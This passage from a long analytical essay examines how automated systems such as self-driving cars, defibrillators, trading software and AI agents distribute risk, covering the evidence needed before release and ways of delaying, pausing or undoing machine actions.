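An example shows what the weights do. Suppose one path gives a cyclist a risk of 20 thousandths and the car's passenger none, while another gives the cyclist 8 and the passenger 14. The average risk is 10 on the first path and 11 on the second, so a planner that minimises only average risk takes the first and leaves all of the risk with the cyclist. But the gap between the two people is 20 on the first path and 6 on the second. If the planner gives this inequality the same weight as average risk, the scores are 30 and 17, and it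 takes the second path. It would still take the second path if inequality had only a tenth of the weight.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios with equal weights on the principles, and compared it with a selfish planner that considered only the car's own risk. The highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower with the ethical planner, while the highest risks to the car itself were similar. Few accidents happened in the simulation, and the total harm to other road users was about the same with both planners. They left the responsibility principle out of the test because the simulated people did not react to the car. The results suggest that a planner can protect pedestrians with little added risk to passengers, but the equal weights were only an example, and Geisslinger and colleagues leave the choice of real ones to "a social consensus".

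### Dilemmas and ordinary driving

A self-driving car will hardly ever have to choose between three friends and a man on the footpath, and it might not recognize the choice if it did. Hölzer notes that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age or gender and sometimes cannot even count the people in front of them. Swerving also adds dangers the car is bad at predicting, such as loose ground or somebody it hasn't detected. He concludes that the car should brake in its lane by default. Hölzer works for Mercedes-Benz, and carmakers have an obvious interest in a simple rule, but that doesn't make his point about sensors wrong.

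Even this default distributes risk. At 50 km/h and 12 metres from a pedestrian, a car that only brakes will hit her at about 18 km/h, while one that swerves into an empty lane will miss her. Regulation 157 sensibly allows such a swerve. Kirchmair adds that with millions of cars on the road, even extraordinary cases will eventually happen.

Still, ordinary driving probably matters more. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has urged ethicists to look at mundane situations, such as overtaking a cyclist, instead of runaway trolleys. Moving further out protects the cyclist but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic, while waiting behind her delays the passengers. If a fleet overtakes cyclists a million times a day, with a one-in-100-million chance of killing the cyclist each time, it will kill three or four a year. An extra half-metre of space that halved the chance would save one or two of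 them, which is more than any rule about the three friends is likely to save.

### What Germany decided

Germany has gone further than most countries in writing rules for dilemmas. In 2017, a government ethics commission published 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*. Parliament passed an Autonomous Driving Act in 2021, and a decree followed in 2022. The comparison below uses Kirchmair's English wording of the law.

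| Question | Commission's rules | German law |
|---|---|---|
| People or property? | Accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people | Human life has the highest priority |
| May the car consider age, gender or health? | No | No weighting by personal characteristics |
| May it sacrifice one person to save several? | No offsetting of victims, though general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | No rule |
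| Occupants or outsiders? | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice those who are not involved | Outsiders' protection must not rank below that of occupants |

The decree's rule on occupants, which Kirchmair says people call the "Mercedes rule", is a response to a Mercedes representative's statement that the company's cars would put their occupants first.

The commission struggled most with whether a car may weigh numbers of lives. It reasoned that a program which lowers everybody's risk equally is in everybody's interest before anyone knows who will be hurt, much as vaccination is even though it harms a few people. But it refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. It followed a 2006 judgment of Germany's constitutional court, under which the state may not sacrifice innocent people for the sake of others, because that would treat them as mere instruments. These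 positions are hard to combine in software, since the same code that lowers everyone's risk also steers the car when it hits a particular person. The commission could not agree about cases in which several people are already in danger and the car can only affect how many die. *What's right and what's wrong in a world where machines drive us*, in Engineering News, reports that the commission asked for more research and that the government replied that work on dilemmas would continue.

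Kirchmair criticises the law for leaving this open, partly because surveys find that most people want cars to save the larger number. Hölzer disputes some of that evidence. Kirchmair's book with Norbert Paulo reports that 81.6% of participants in one study preferred to save more lives even when they could choose to treat both groups equally. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and found that the book had apparently reversed the figures, since 81.6% preferred equal treatment and 17.9% preferred to save more lives.

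The provisions that Kirchmair describes also don't specify how likely danger must be before a car acts. A car that brakes at a 1% chance of danger and one that brakes only when the chance reaches 9% could both be described as "designed to avoid and reduce harm".

### Who sets the rule and who can object

*World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, from the Technical University of Munich, includes an interview with Christoph Lütge, a member of the German commission, under the heading "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies." But if the law offers only general principles, a programmer or her manager has to supply the numbers. Kirchmair argues that the law must decide, because companies and private individuals have no right to settle questions of life and death for strangers except in an emergency. In *AI4People*, Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021) propose that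 legislators set the priorities between conflicting rights after working with the groups concerned. Letting each owner choose the car's settings is the worst option, because pedestrians would have no say in them.

It would be easier for a legislator to regulate what a car does than to set the probability of danger at which it must brake, because one company's system may estimate 1% in a situation where another's estimates 5%. A rule could require a car travelling at 50 km/h to stop for an adult who appears 25 metres ahead, and limit how often it brakes hard unnecessarily. Engineers could decide how to meet both requirements, and people without technical training could argue about whether the requirements were right.

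To contest an advance rule, people need to know what it is and be able to take their objections to someone with the power to change it. In August 2023, people in San Francisco could take theirs to California's utilities commission, which was considering whether to let Waymo and its rival Cruise run paid robotaxis throughout the city at all hours. Residents testified for hours and the fire department complained that the cars got in the way of its crews, but the commission approved the expansion by three votes to one. The objectors could argue about the service as a whole and about incidents they had seen, but hardly about how sure the cars had to be before braking, because the companies had not told them.

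There is less to object to at the federal level because, as Cooper and Levy explain, the US road safety regulator relies on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles before sale. Anyone can petition the regulator to write a new safety standard, but petitioners who don't know the current thresholds will find it hard to show that those thresholds are wrong.

The German commission proposed a better approach in its Rule 12, under which those who write guidance on programming automated vehicles should make it as transparent as possible, publish it and have an independent body review it. Lütge and colleagues suggest that each country authorise an organisation to examine a car's code and data after a fatal crash. The same organisation could also examine them before the cars go into service.

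Publishing the results of standard tests would tell people what a car does without revealing how. This would avoid most of the problems companies will raise with publishing the rule itself, which are that it gives away trade secrets and that people who know exactly when a car will brake may step in front of it for fun. Pedestrians already expect a car to stop for them, so the test results would probably add little to that second risk.

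Who takes part also matters. The German commission's 14 members included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen and the president of the country's largest motoring club, but nobody from a pedestrians' or cyclists' organisation. Future victims cannot organise because they don't know who they are, and each person's risk is too small to justify attending a hearing. Schools, cycling groups and disabled people's organisations can speak for them. For instance, before a company sends its cars past a primary school, the parents could ask how often the software fails to detect a six-year-old, and how much slower the cars would have to go to make up for it.

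## When there is enough evidence to release such a system

A bank can release a mediocre loan program and rely on appeals to correct many of its mistakes. If the program wrongly refuses 5% of applicants and reviewers correct four in five of those refusals, only 1% of applicants end up wrongly refused. Nobody can correct a fatal error by a car's braking software afterwards, so the company has to check the software before releasing it, because pedestrians are exposed to whatever error rate it has on the day it goes into service.

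A bank can often wait for an applicant to point out its error. A pedestrian usually can't report a braking error until it has hurt her, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the company to show that its cars are safe before it releases them. It is harder to say how much evidence the company should need, because fatal crashes are so rare that a dangerous car can travel a very long way without one.

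### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet kills one person every 100 million miles on average. It still has a 37% chance of driving its first 100 million miles without killing anyone, a 14% chance of driving 200 million and a 5% chance of driving 300 million. This is the idea behind the "rule of three", by which one can be 95% confident that an event's rate is below 3/n if it has not happened in n trials.

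To derive it, let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−nF) when F is tiny. For 95% confidence, a fleet with a death rate of F should have no more than a one-in-twenty chance of such a clean record:

e^(−nF) ≤ 0.05, so nF ≥ ln 20 ≈ 3, and n ≥ 3/F.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. The fleet would need 64 million miles for 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, and more than 420 million for 99%.

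The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. After two deaths, the same test would require about 580 million miles. For a regulator to estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and kill about 96 people. That would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

A company can learn about injuries long before it can learn about deaths. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would pass the equivalent test. A low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, though. The miles also count only for the software and roads used. A good record in sunny Phoenix is weak evidence about safety in snow, and some of the old record no longer applies after a major software update.

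### Evidence from before the first mile

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the distance a car has driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody would develop a car without first taking many precautions. The writer and his colleagues prefer to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had.

Suppose a fleet is either four times as safe as human drivers or twice as dangerous, and that engineers with no evidence either way put the odds at 50:50. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be 87% confident that the fleet is safer. If simulations and track tests had already made them 80% confident, they should be 96% confident after the same 100 million miles.

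The 80% starting figure needs a justification. A company that picks its own figure can make a short record look sufficient, so someone outside the company needs to examine how it chose that figure. Companies can set out their reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo uses one, and also tests its software on simulated versions of real fatal crashes. In a set from Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are impressive, but Waymo ran the simulations itself, and simulated pedestrians behave only as programmed.

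### What the robotaxi record shows

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Two analyses compare them with human drivers in the same areas.

| | Waymo's analysis | Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
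| Human crashes | Police records, raised to allow for unreported injuries | Police records, not raised |
| Waymo crashes | Those reported to the federal regulator | Only those a reasonable person would have reported to the police |
| Crashes causing injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or about three instead of 58. It counts seven injury crashes involving pedestrians instead of 93. The comparison includes every crash with an injury, whoever was at fault. Waymo is analysing its own product, but its methods come from peer-reviewed papers and it publishes the data for others to check.

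The other study comes from an organisation funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read 736 reports of crashes involving self-driving cars and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They did this because the companies had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes. Only 22% of the reports described a crash that they judged a driver would have reported. Counting only such crashes, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer than human drivers.

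That figure varied a good deal between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where there were few crashes. The San Francisco reduction may be understated because the study's figures for human drivers cover the whole urban area, whereas Waymo adjusts for its cars spending more time in the dense parts, where people crash more.

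The two studies are not fully independent, since both rely on Waymo's mileage and on crash reports that the companies wrote. Neither covers motorways. Waymo's cars may also drive at different times of day from the average driver, which the studies can't adjust for because the figures for human mileage are not broken down by hour. But these problems could not easily explain an 82% reduction. On ordinary streets in the cities where it operates, Waymo's fleet has very probably injured far fewer people than human drivers would have over the same distance.

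Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, found three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars up to August 2026, and no proof that a Waymo caused any of them. Reyes is a Texas injury lawyer who compiled the cases from public records.

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a Waymo was one of several vehicles in a collision. Waymo blamed a human driver, according to NBC Bay Area.
- In Tempe in September 2025, a motorcycle hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, and a second vehicle then struck the rider.
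- In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of a Waymo in the opposite lane, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) describes. Waymo says its car had slowed to about 5 mph.

Two of these crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, human drivers would have killed about three people over that distance. With only two deaths, the fleet's true rate could be anywhere from a tiny fraction of the human rate to more than twice it. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistical result on deaths.

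Anyone who leaves out the two crashes because other drivers seem to have started them must also leave out the deaths in which a human driver was blameless, since careful human drivers are also hit by other people. Leaving out the crashes would give Waymo a clean record over just short of the 275 million miles, but leaving out those deaths lowers the human rate and so raises the distance required. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which reviewed 78 of Waymo's more serious crashes, found that many involved bad mistakes by somebody else.

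None of this evidence was available when Waymo began carrying passengers without a driver. It is also of little use for judging other companies' cars. IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for them because the companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

### The value of waiting

A regulator who is unsure about a new system can wait for more evidence. Arrow and Fisher's redwood forest example suggests that waiting has some value when the decision is irreversible. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, proved a similar result the same year, using the example of a ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forests. He showed that planners who replace an uncertain benefit with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

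A hypothetical driving system has a 70% chance of saving 100 lives a year and a 30% chance of causing 150 extra deaths a year. After one year, everyone will know which. On average, the system saves a net 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25 lives in a year. If the regulator can allow a second year only if the system saves lives, the average for that year rises to 0.7 × 100 = 70 lives saved.

| Policy | First year | Second year | Total expected lives saved |
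|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Wait a year, then release only if it is safe | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Release now, and withdraw after a year if it is dangerous | 25 | 70 | 95 |

The system and what the regulator learns are the same in every row. Releasing the system with a way to withdraw it is better than waiting, which is better than releasing it permanently.

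OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis uses the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Here it is 45 lives, because a regulator who waits and learns the answer can expect to save 70, while one who waits and learns nothing would release the system in the second year and expect to save 25. Waiting also gives up the 25 lives the system could be expected to save in the first year, so its net advantage over a permanent release is 20 lives.

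The 95 is an average, and it includes a 30% chance that 150 people die before the withdrawal. It also assumes that withdrawal is immediate. If officials take another six months to get a dangerous system off the road, the total drops from 95 to 72.5, hardly better than waiting, and if they take seven months, waiting is better. Withdrawals are often slow because passengers have come to depend on the service, the company disputes the data and nobody wants to write off thousands of cars. A regulator who plans to release early therefore needs to decide in advance who can withdraw the permission, on what evidence and how fast.

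The result also depends on two other assumptions. The first is that the chance that the system is dangerous is no higher than 40%. Above that, the system is expected to kill more people in its first year than it saves, so waiting is better even when withdrawal is easy. The second is that a year of waiting reveals whether the system is dangerous, which may not happen if the only way to find out is to put the cars on public roads.

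A small trial is one compromise. With a tenth of the cars, a dangerous system would kill 15 people in the first year instead of 150. If the trial were still large enough to reveal the danger, the expected total would be 72.5 lives. But a smaller fleet gathers evidence more slowly, which is the problem Kalra and Paddock identified.

### Deaths caused by delay

Waiting can kill people too. In the example, if release is delayed, there is a 70% chance that 100 people will die whom the system would have saved. Those deaths are as irreversible as any a machine causes. Nobody will ever be able to identify the victims, and they have no appeal either.

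RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled road deaths in 500 possible futures to compare releasing self-driving cars early with waiting until they are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures. In one, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are only 10% safer than the average driver, and improve until they are 90% safer by 2035. They save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives. Early release saved more lives in the long run in every future the model covered.

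Much of this depends on how cars improve. Kalra and Groves assumed that they get safer faster when there are more of them on the road, so holding them back delays the improvement as well as the benefit. If companies can learn most of what they need from simulation and supervised driving, delay costs less. The two scenarios are also 20 years apart. They make a good case against demanding perfection but a much weaker one against a six-month inspection. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, and said that this had no influence on the work.)

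A bigger difficulty is that somebody has to know the cars are 10% safer before releasing them on that ground. By the method in Kalra's earlier paper with Paddock, estimating a death rate to within 10% would take about 35 billion miles of driving, so in practice nobody could tell a car that was 10% safer from one that was 10% more dangerous. RAND concedes that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. A regulator who followed the 10% rule would therefore be relying on a forecast of the cars' safety.

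Kalra also accepted that a backlash against one crash could stop the whole industry and lead to more deaths than any cautious rule would. She thought the right time to release a system was probably when it was somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Teoh and colleagues give some support to the worry about a backlash. They say that two crashes, Uber's in Tempe and one in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both programmes.

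### What a good average can hide

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue that fewer deaths overall would not be enough. They agree that self-driving cars should do less harm than human drivers, but treat this as one requirement among several.

Part of their case is about who gets hurt. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but everyone who still dies is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives on balance, but the pedestrians gain nothing in return for their extra risk, and many of them never chose to be involved with the car.

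Comparing a self-driving car with an average can also credit the software with safety gains that come from the car's other equipment. New cars have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Suppose human drivers in ordinary cars kill ten people over a given distance, human drivers in new cars kill seven, and the self-driving version of the new car kills nine. The company can truthfully advertise a 10% improvement, although its software has made the new car more dangerous. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy".

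They also worry that a bad software update could cause a cluster of deaths across the fleet before the company can reverse it. Years of good results with the old software would give no warning of this.

Finally, they argue that a good record doesn't excuse a particular piece of bad driving. Someone who has saved a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". Similarly, a car that runs a red light and kills somebody has still driven badly, however many crashes the rest of the fleet has avoided.

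Some of these problems do not show up in Waymo's figures. Pedestrians and cyclists have benefited at least as much as car occupants. An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than the newest human-driven cars, most of which have modern safety equipment, so a risk subsidy is an unlikely explanation. Koopman and Widen also feared that robotaxis would brake unexpectedly and be hit from behind more often, but Teoh and colleagues found that this happened to Waymo's cars 40% less often than to human drivers.

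Road workers are among the groups Koopman and Widen say might be overlooked in an average, and Waymo has had trouble with construction zones. It began offering motorway trips in California in November 2025. Curry (2026) reports in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* that it recalled its software in June 2026 after 13 incidents involving motorway construction zones. It resumed motorway rides in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on US Route 101.

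Six days later, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from motorways and called their operation there an "imminent hazard", according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The department also cited a car that had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo says the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It suspended driverless motorway rides across the country.

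The 82% reduction was measured only on surface streets and only for crashes that injured someone, so this danger could not have shown up in it. The episode is also a fair test of whether a permission can be reversed. The department acted within a week in November, and it could restrict motorway driving without stopping the rest of the service. But the same fault had appeared in the spring, and Waymo's first correction didn't fix it.

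Koopman and Widen's conditions have a drawback, because each one gives a regulator another reason to refuse release. Refusing Goodall's hypothetical car would mean 900 more deaths, and it isn't obvious that fairness to pedestrians justifies that. Their case is much stronger where the company could fix the flaw without holding back the whole system. Keeping robotaxis off motorways until they can recognise a line of cones does little harm, because passengers can still take the slower streets.

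### Who decides before the cars go on sale

European governments approve a new type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Koopman and Widen explain that independent testers examine the vehicle and the government then issues a certificate. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the federal regulator may check afterwards. Britain has written a standard specifically for self-driving cars.

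| Place | Who decides before release | What the cars must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A national approval authority | Vehicle-approval rules, with no unreasonable risk |
| Great Britain | The government, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Principles aimed at safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers |
| United States (federal) | The manufacturer | Federal safety standards, mostly for equipment and crash protection |
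| California | State agencies, through permits | State conditions on where and how the cars may operate |

The British standard is stricter than it may sound. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, because nobody knows how many miles the rest drive. A careful and competent driver is much safer than that average. If such drivers killed half as many people per mile as the average driver, the rule of three would require 550 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. The Act also requires principles aimed at making British roads safer overall than they would be without the cars. Under the Act, a better average is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and Koopman and Widen take much the same position.

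Britain has not yet fully implemented the scheme. In 2025 the government set a target of doing so in the second half of 2027, and planned to permit small pilot services for passengers from spring 2026.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved two versions of its global regulations, one for countries that approve vehicles before sale and one for countries that let manufacturers certify their own. Both rely on a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, physical tests and reporting after release. Countries that approve vehicles before sale have six months to object to a new UN regulation, so their version should take effect in early 2027. The other version does not change American law unless the United States adopts it.

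Prior approval lets someone outside the company block a car before it hurts anyone. But officials have some reason to be too cautious, because they will hear about anyone the car kills but never learn whom it would have saved if they had approved it sooner. They can also approve a car and miss a fault, as California's experience with motorways shows.

California requires more than the federal government does. Its motor vehicle department issues permits for driverless cars, and its utilities commission must also approve services that carry passengers. On 14 August, the commission approved Waymo's passenger safety plan for a larger area and a new vehicle, more than six months after the company applied (CPUC, 2026). Waymo has built a very large service under this system, which is some evidence that prior approval need not stop the technology.

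### The Cybercab query

Tesla began commercial rides in its Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that it met all the applicable federal safety standards, so it did not need anyone to approve the design. The same day, the regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into how Tesla had reached that conclusion (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 cars. NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026) reports that dozens of them were already on the streets for the launch.

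Many of the tests assume a driver's seat and a steering wheel, so NHTSA wants to know how far Tesla relied on a judgment that some of the standards did not apply to a car without controls. The regulator is asking for this evidence after the rides have begun, whereas a European authority would ask before the first car was sold. The inquiry is not a finding that Tesla did anything wrong, and the company may have good answers.

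The inquiry is also narrow. The federal standards cover things such as tyre-pressure warnings, rear-view cameras and crash protection, so a manufacturer can comply with them without proving that its software drives as well as a careful person. If the software turns out to be dangerous, the regulator can seek a recall and victims can sue, which gives Tesla a reason to be careful.

Driving on public roads will provide better evidence. If all 1,000 Cybercabs drove 60,000 miles a year, they would need four and a half years to cover 275 million miles, but they would pass 3.9 million, the minimum for a comparison of injuries, in less than a month. Outsiders would need the cars' mileage to make that comparison. Tesla must report its crashes to the regulator, but as Teoh and colleagues point out, no national rule requires a company to report its miles.

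## Delaying, pausing and undoing machine actions

Testing before release always misses some errors, so designers also have to plan for a machine that is about to do the wrong thing or has just done it. An appeal can pause a decision while somebody checks it, and cancel it afterwards. Engineers can provide some of this protection by making the machine wait, making its actions reversible, or having it take a partial action before the full one. The affected person still gets no hearing, and each method only works under a condition that emergency braking often doesn't meet.

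| Method | Condition | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the act | Waiting brings better information, and the act will still work afterwards | A defibrillator waits a minute before treating a moderately fast heartbeat | A car waits a second before braking for a pedestrian just ahead |
| Make the effect undoable | Someone can restore the earlier state before other people are affected | An exchange cancels a share sale at a penny | A program emails a confidential file to a stranger |
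| Commit in stages | The first step does little harm and keeps the later steps available | A car brakes lightly while it checks for a hazard | A car pulls over with a person trapped underneath |

### Longer delays in implanted defibrillators

An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heart and automatically treats dangerously fast rhythms. It can send a burst of small electrical pulses, known as pacing, or give a shock. It sometimes treats a fast heartbeat that isn't dangerous, and the patient has no chance to object beforehand.

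Doctors used to assume that implanted defibrillators should act quickly. The MADIT-RIT trial tested this by randomly assigning 1,500 patients to one of three device settings. The patients had weak hearts but had never had one of the dangerous rhythms the devices treat. The figures below come from the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012).

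| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| At 170 to 199 beats a minute | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Monitor only | Treat after 60 seconds |
| At 200 to 249 | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds |
| At 250 or more | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |
| Had inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
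| Had appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Fainted | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

The longer delays prevented most of the inappropriate treatment and most of the appropriate treatment, yet patients fainted no more often. Many of the slower dangerous rhythms apparently stop by themselves if the device waits a minute. The conventional devices had often identified the rhythm correctly but treated it unnecessarily.

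The evidence on deaths supports a higher action threshold more than a longer delay. Deaths clearly fell in the high-rate group, whose devices mostly left the slower rhythms untreated, but the smaller reduction in the delayed group could be chance (p = 0.06). It is also unclear why fewer patients died, since the settings changed the amount of pacing much more than the number of shocks. The American College of Cardiology suggested that pacing itself might do harm, and called the results hypothesis-generating. Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, funded the trial. But *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* reports that several randomised trials have found less inappropriate treatment with higher thresholds and longer detection times.

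In *AHA*, Stuart quotes the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff, who advised doctors to wait for "certainty of detection" before treatment. Wilkoff accepted that devices would then miss some important rhythms.

That advice to wait would be terrible for a car close to a pedestrian. A heart beating 180 times a minute usually pumps enough blood to keep the patient going for a while, and treatment will usually still work after a one-minute wait. A car at 50 km/h covers 35 metres even in the 2.5 seconds that the trial allowed for the fastest heart rhythms, and by then it is too late to brake.

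Uber's one-second delay in Tempe had a similar purpose to the defibrillator delays. The trial's delays were shorter for faster heart rates, but Uber's stayed the same however close the danger was.

### Pauses in the Flash Crash

Trading programs act faster than cars, but a market can usually stop for a few seconds without injuring anyone. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about 20 minutes. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, told Congress that the Dow Jones index lost 573 points in five minutes and regained 543 in about a minute and a half (*Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, 2010).

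During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, one stock that opened and closed above $40 traded at a penny. Dealers had posted offers to buy at a penny as placeholders, never expecting anyone to accept them. Many investors had left automatic orders to sell at whatever price was available, so when the ordinary buyers withdrew, the exchanges' computers matched those orders with the placeholders. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, thought a human would probably have prevented such trades.

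The futures market's main contract, the E-mini, which tracks the S&P 500 share index, had an automatic pause. The exchange's software stops trading in it for five seconds when a chain of automatic sell orders threatens to push the price too far, according to the CFTC, the American futures regulator. New orders can arrive during the pause and restore the balance, without anyone having to review individual trades. CME Group, which runs the exchange, said the E-mini stopped falling when the pause began and then rallied, while share prices kept falling. CME Group had an interest in crediting its own safeguard, but its explanation is plausible because five seconds is long enough for other traders and their software to offer to buy.

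A trading pause works much less well if people can trade elsewhere. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices had moved sharply, but orders could still go to exchanges that had not slowed. Schapiro reported disagreement about whether the slowdown steadied prices or worsened the shortage of buyers. In June 2010, the SEC approved a pause across all exchanges for any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes.

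Regulators later replaced this with the price bands described in WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. The bands block trades more than 5% away from the recent price for larger shares and 10% for the rest, and these limits double around the opening and close. The bands prevent trades at a penny, so there is less to undo.

### Cancelling the trades

After the market closed on 6 May, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2.40 and 3 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price before the fall. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities but let many more at very low prices stand.

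The 60% cutoff produced odd results. Suppose a share was worth $40 at 2.40 p.m., fell, and soon returned to $40. An investor who sold it for $15 got the share back, while one who sold for $17 lost $23. The SEC (2010) criticised the exchanges for the unclear process they used to choose the figure, and approved rules that gave them less discretion. For example, in an event affecting 20 or more securities, the exchanges would cancel trades at least 30% away from a reference price. They would normally have to act within 30 minutes of detecting the problem.

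These rules give investors some of what an appeal offers. An authority reviews the trade and can return both sides to their earlier positions, provided neither has acted on the trade in the meantime. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 of those shares at $15 and immediately sold them at $38. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, he must buy 1,000 shares at $40 to honour the sale, so his $23,000 profit becomes a $2,000 loss. Some firms therefore asked the SEC to let exchanges correct the price instead of cancelling the trade. The trader would still have had shares to deliver, but he would have paid much more for them.

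### Knight Capital's losses

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, was running faulty software in the system that sent its orders to exchanges. The system did not register when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. While processing 212 customer orders, it sent more than 4 million orders into the market in 45 minutes, according to the SEC. Knight lost more than $460 million.

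The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging* reports. Most of Knight's mistaken trades had gone through at prices that the cancellation rules accepted. Cancelling them would have moved Knight's loss onto the people on the other side, who had traded at ordinary prices and done nothing wrong. Schapiro defended the decision in Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, saying there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes.

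She was probably right, because an exchange that reversed every costly error would give firms less reason to test their software, and nobody could rely on a completed trade. But the case also shows that whether a trade is reversible can depend on who asks, since the exchange could technically have reversed Knight's trades as easily as it reversed those in the Flash Crash.

Stopping earlier would have helped far more than undoing the trades. Knight's systems had sent its staff 97 emails pointing to the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so if it built up evenly, a control that cut the system off after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million. The industry later proposed "kill switches" that would let exchanges cut off a malfunctioning firm.

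### Sorting software agents' actions by reversibility

A software agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks with other software, such as editing files, sending emails and booking travel. In 2026, several researchers proposed sorting agents' actions by whether anyone can undo them. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, point out that even a more capable agent cannot unsend an email or reverse a settled payment. They propose changing the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel, or scheduling irreversible steps late in the task.

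*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) presents the most detailed scheme, which defines five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | What it means | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Reading a file | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
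| R2 | A further step can make up for it at a known, limited cost | Booking a ticket with a cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs another person or unlimited effort | Changing who can use an account | Ask every time |
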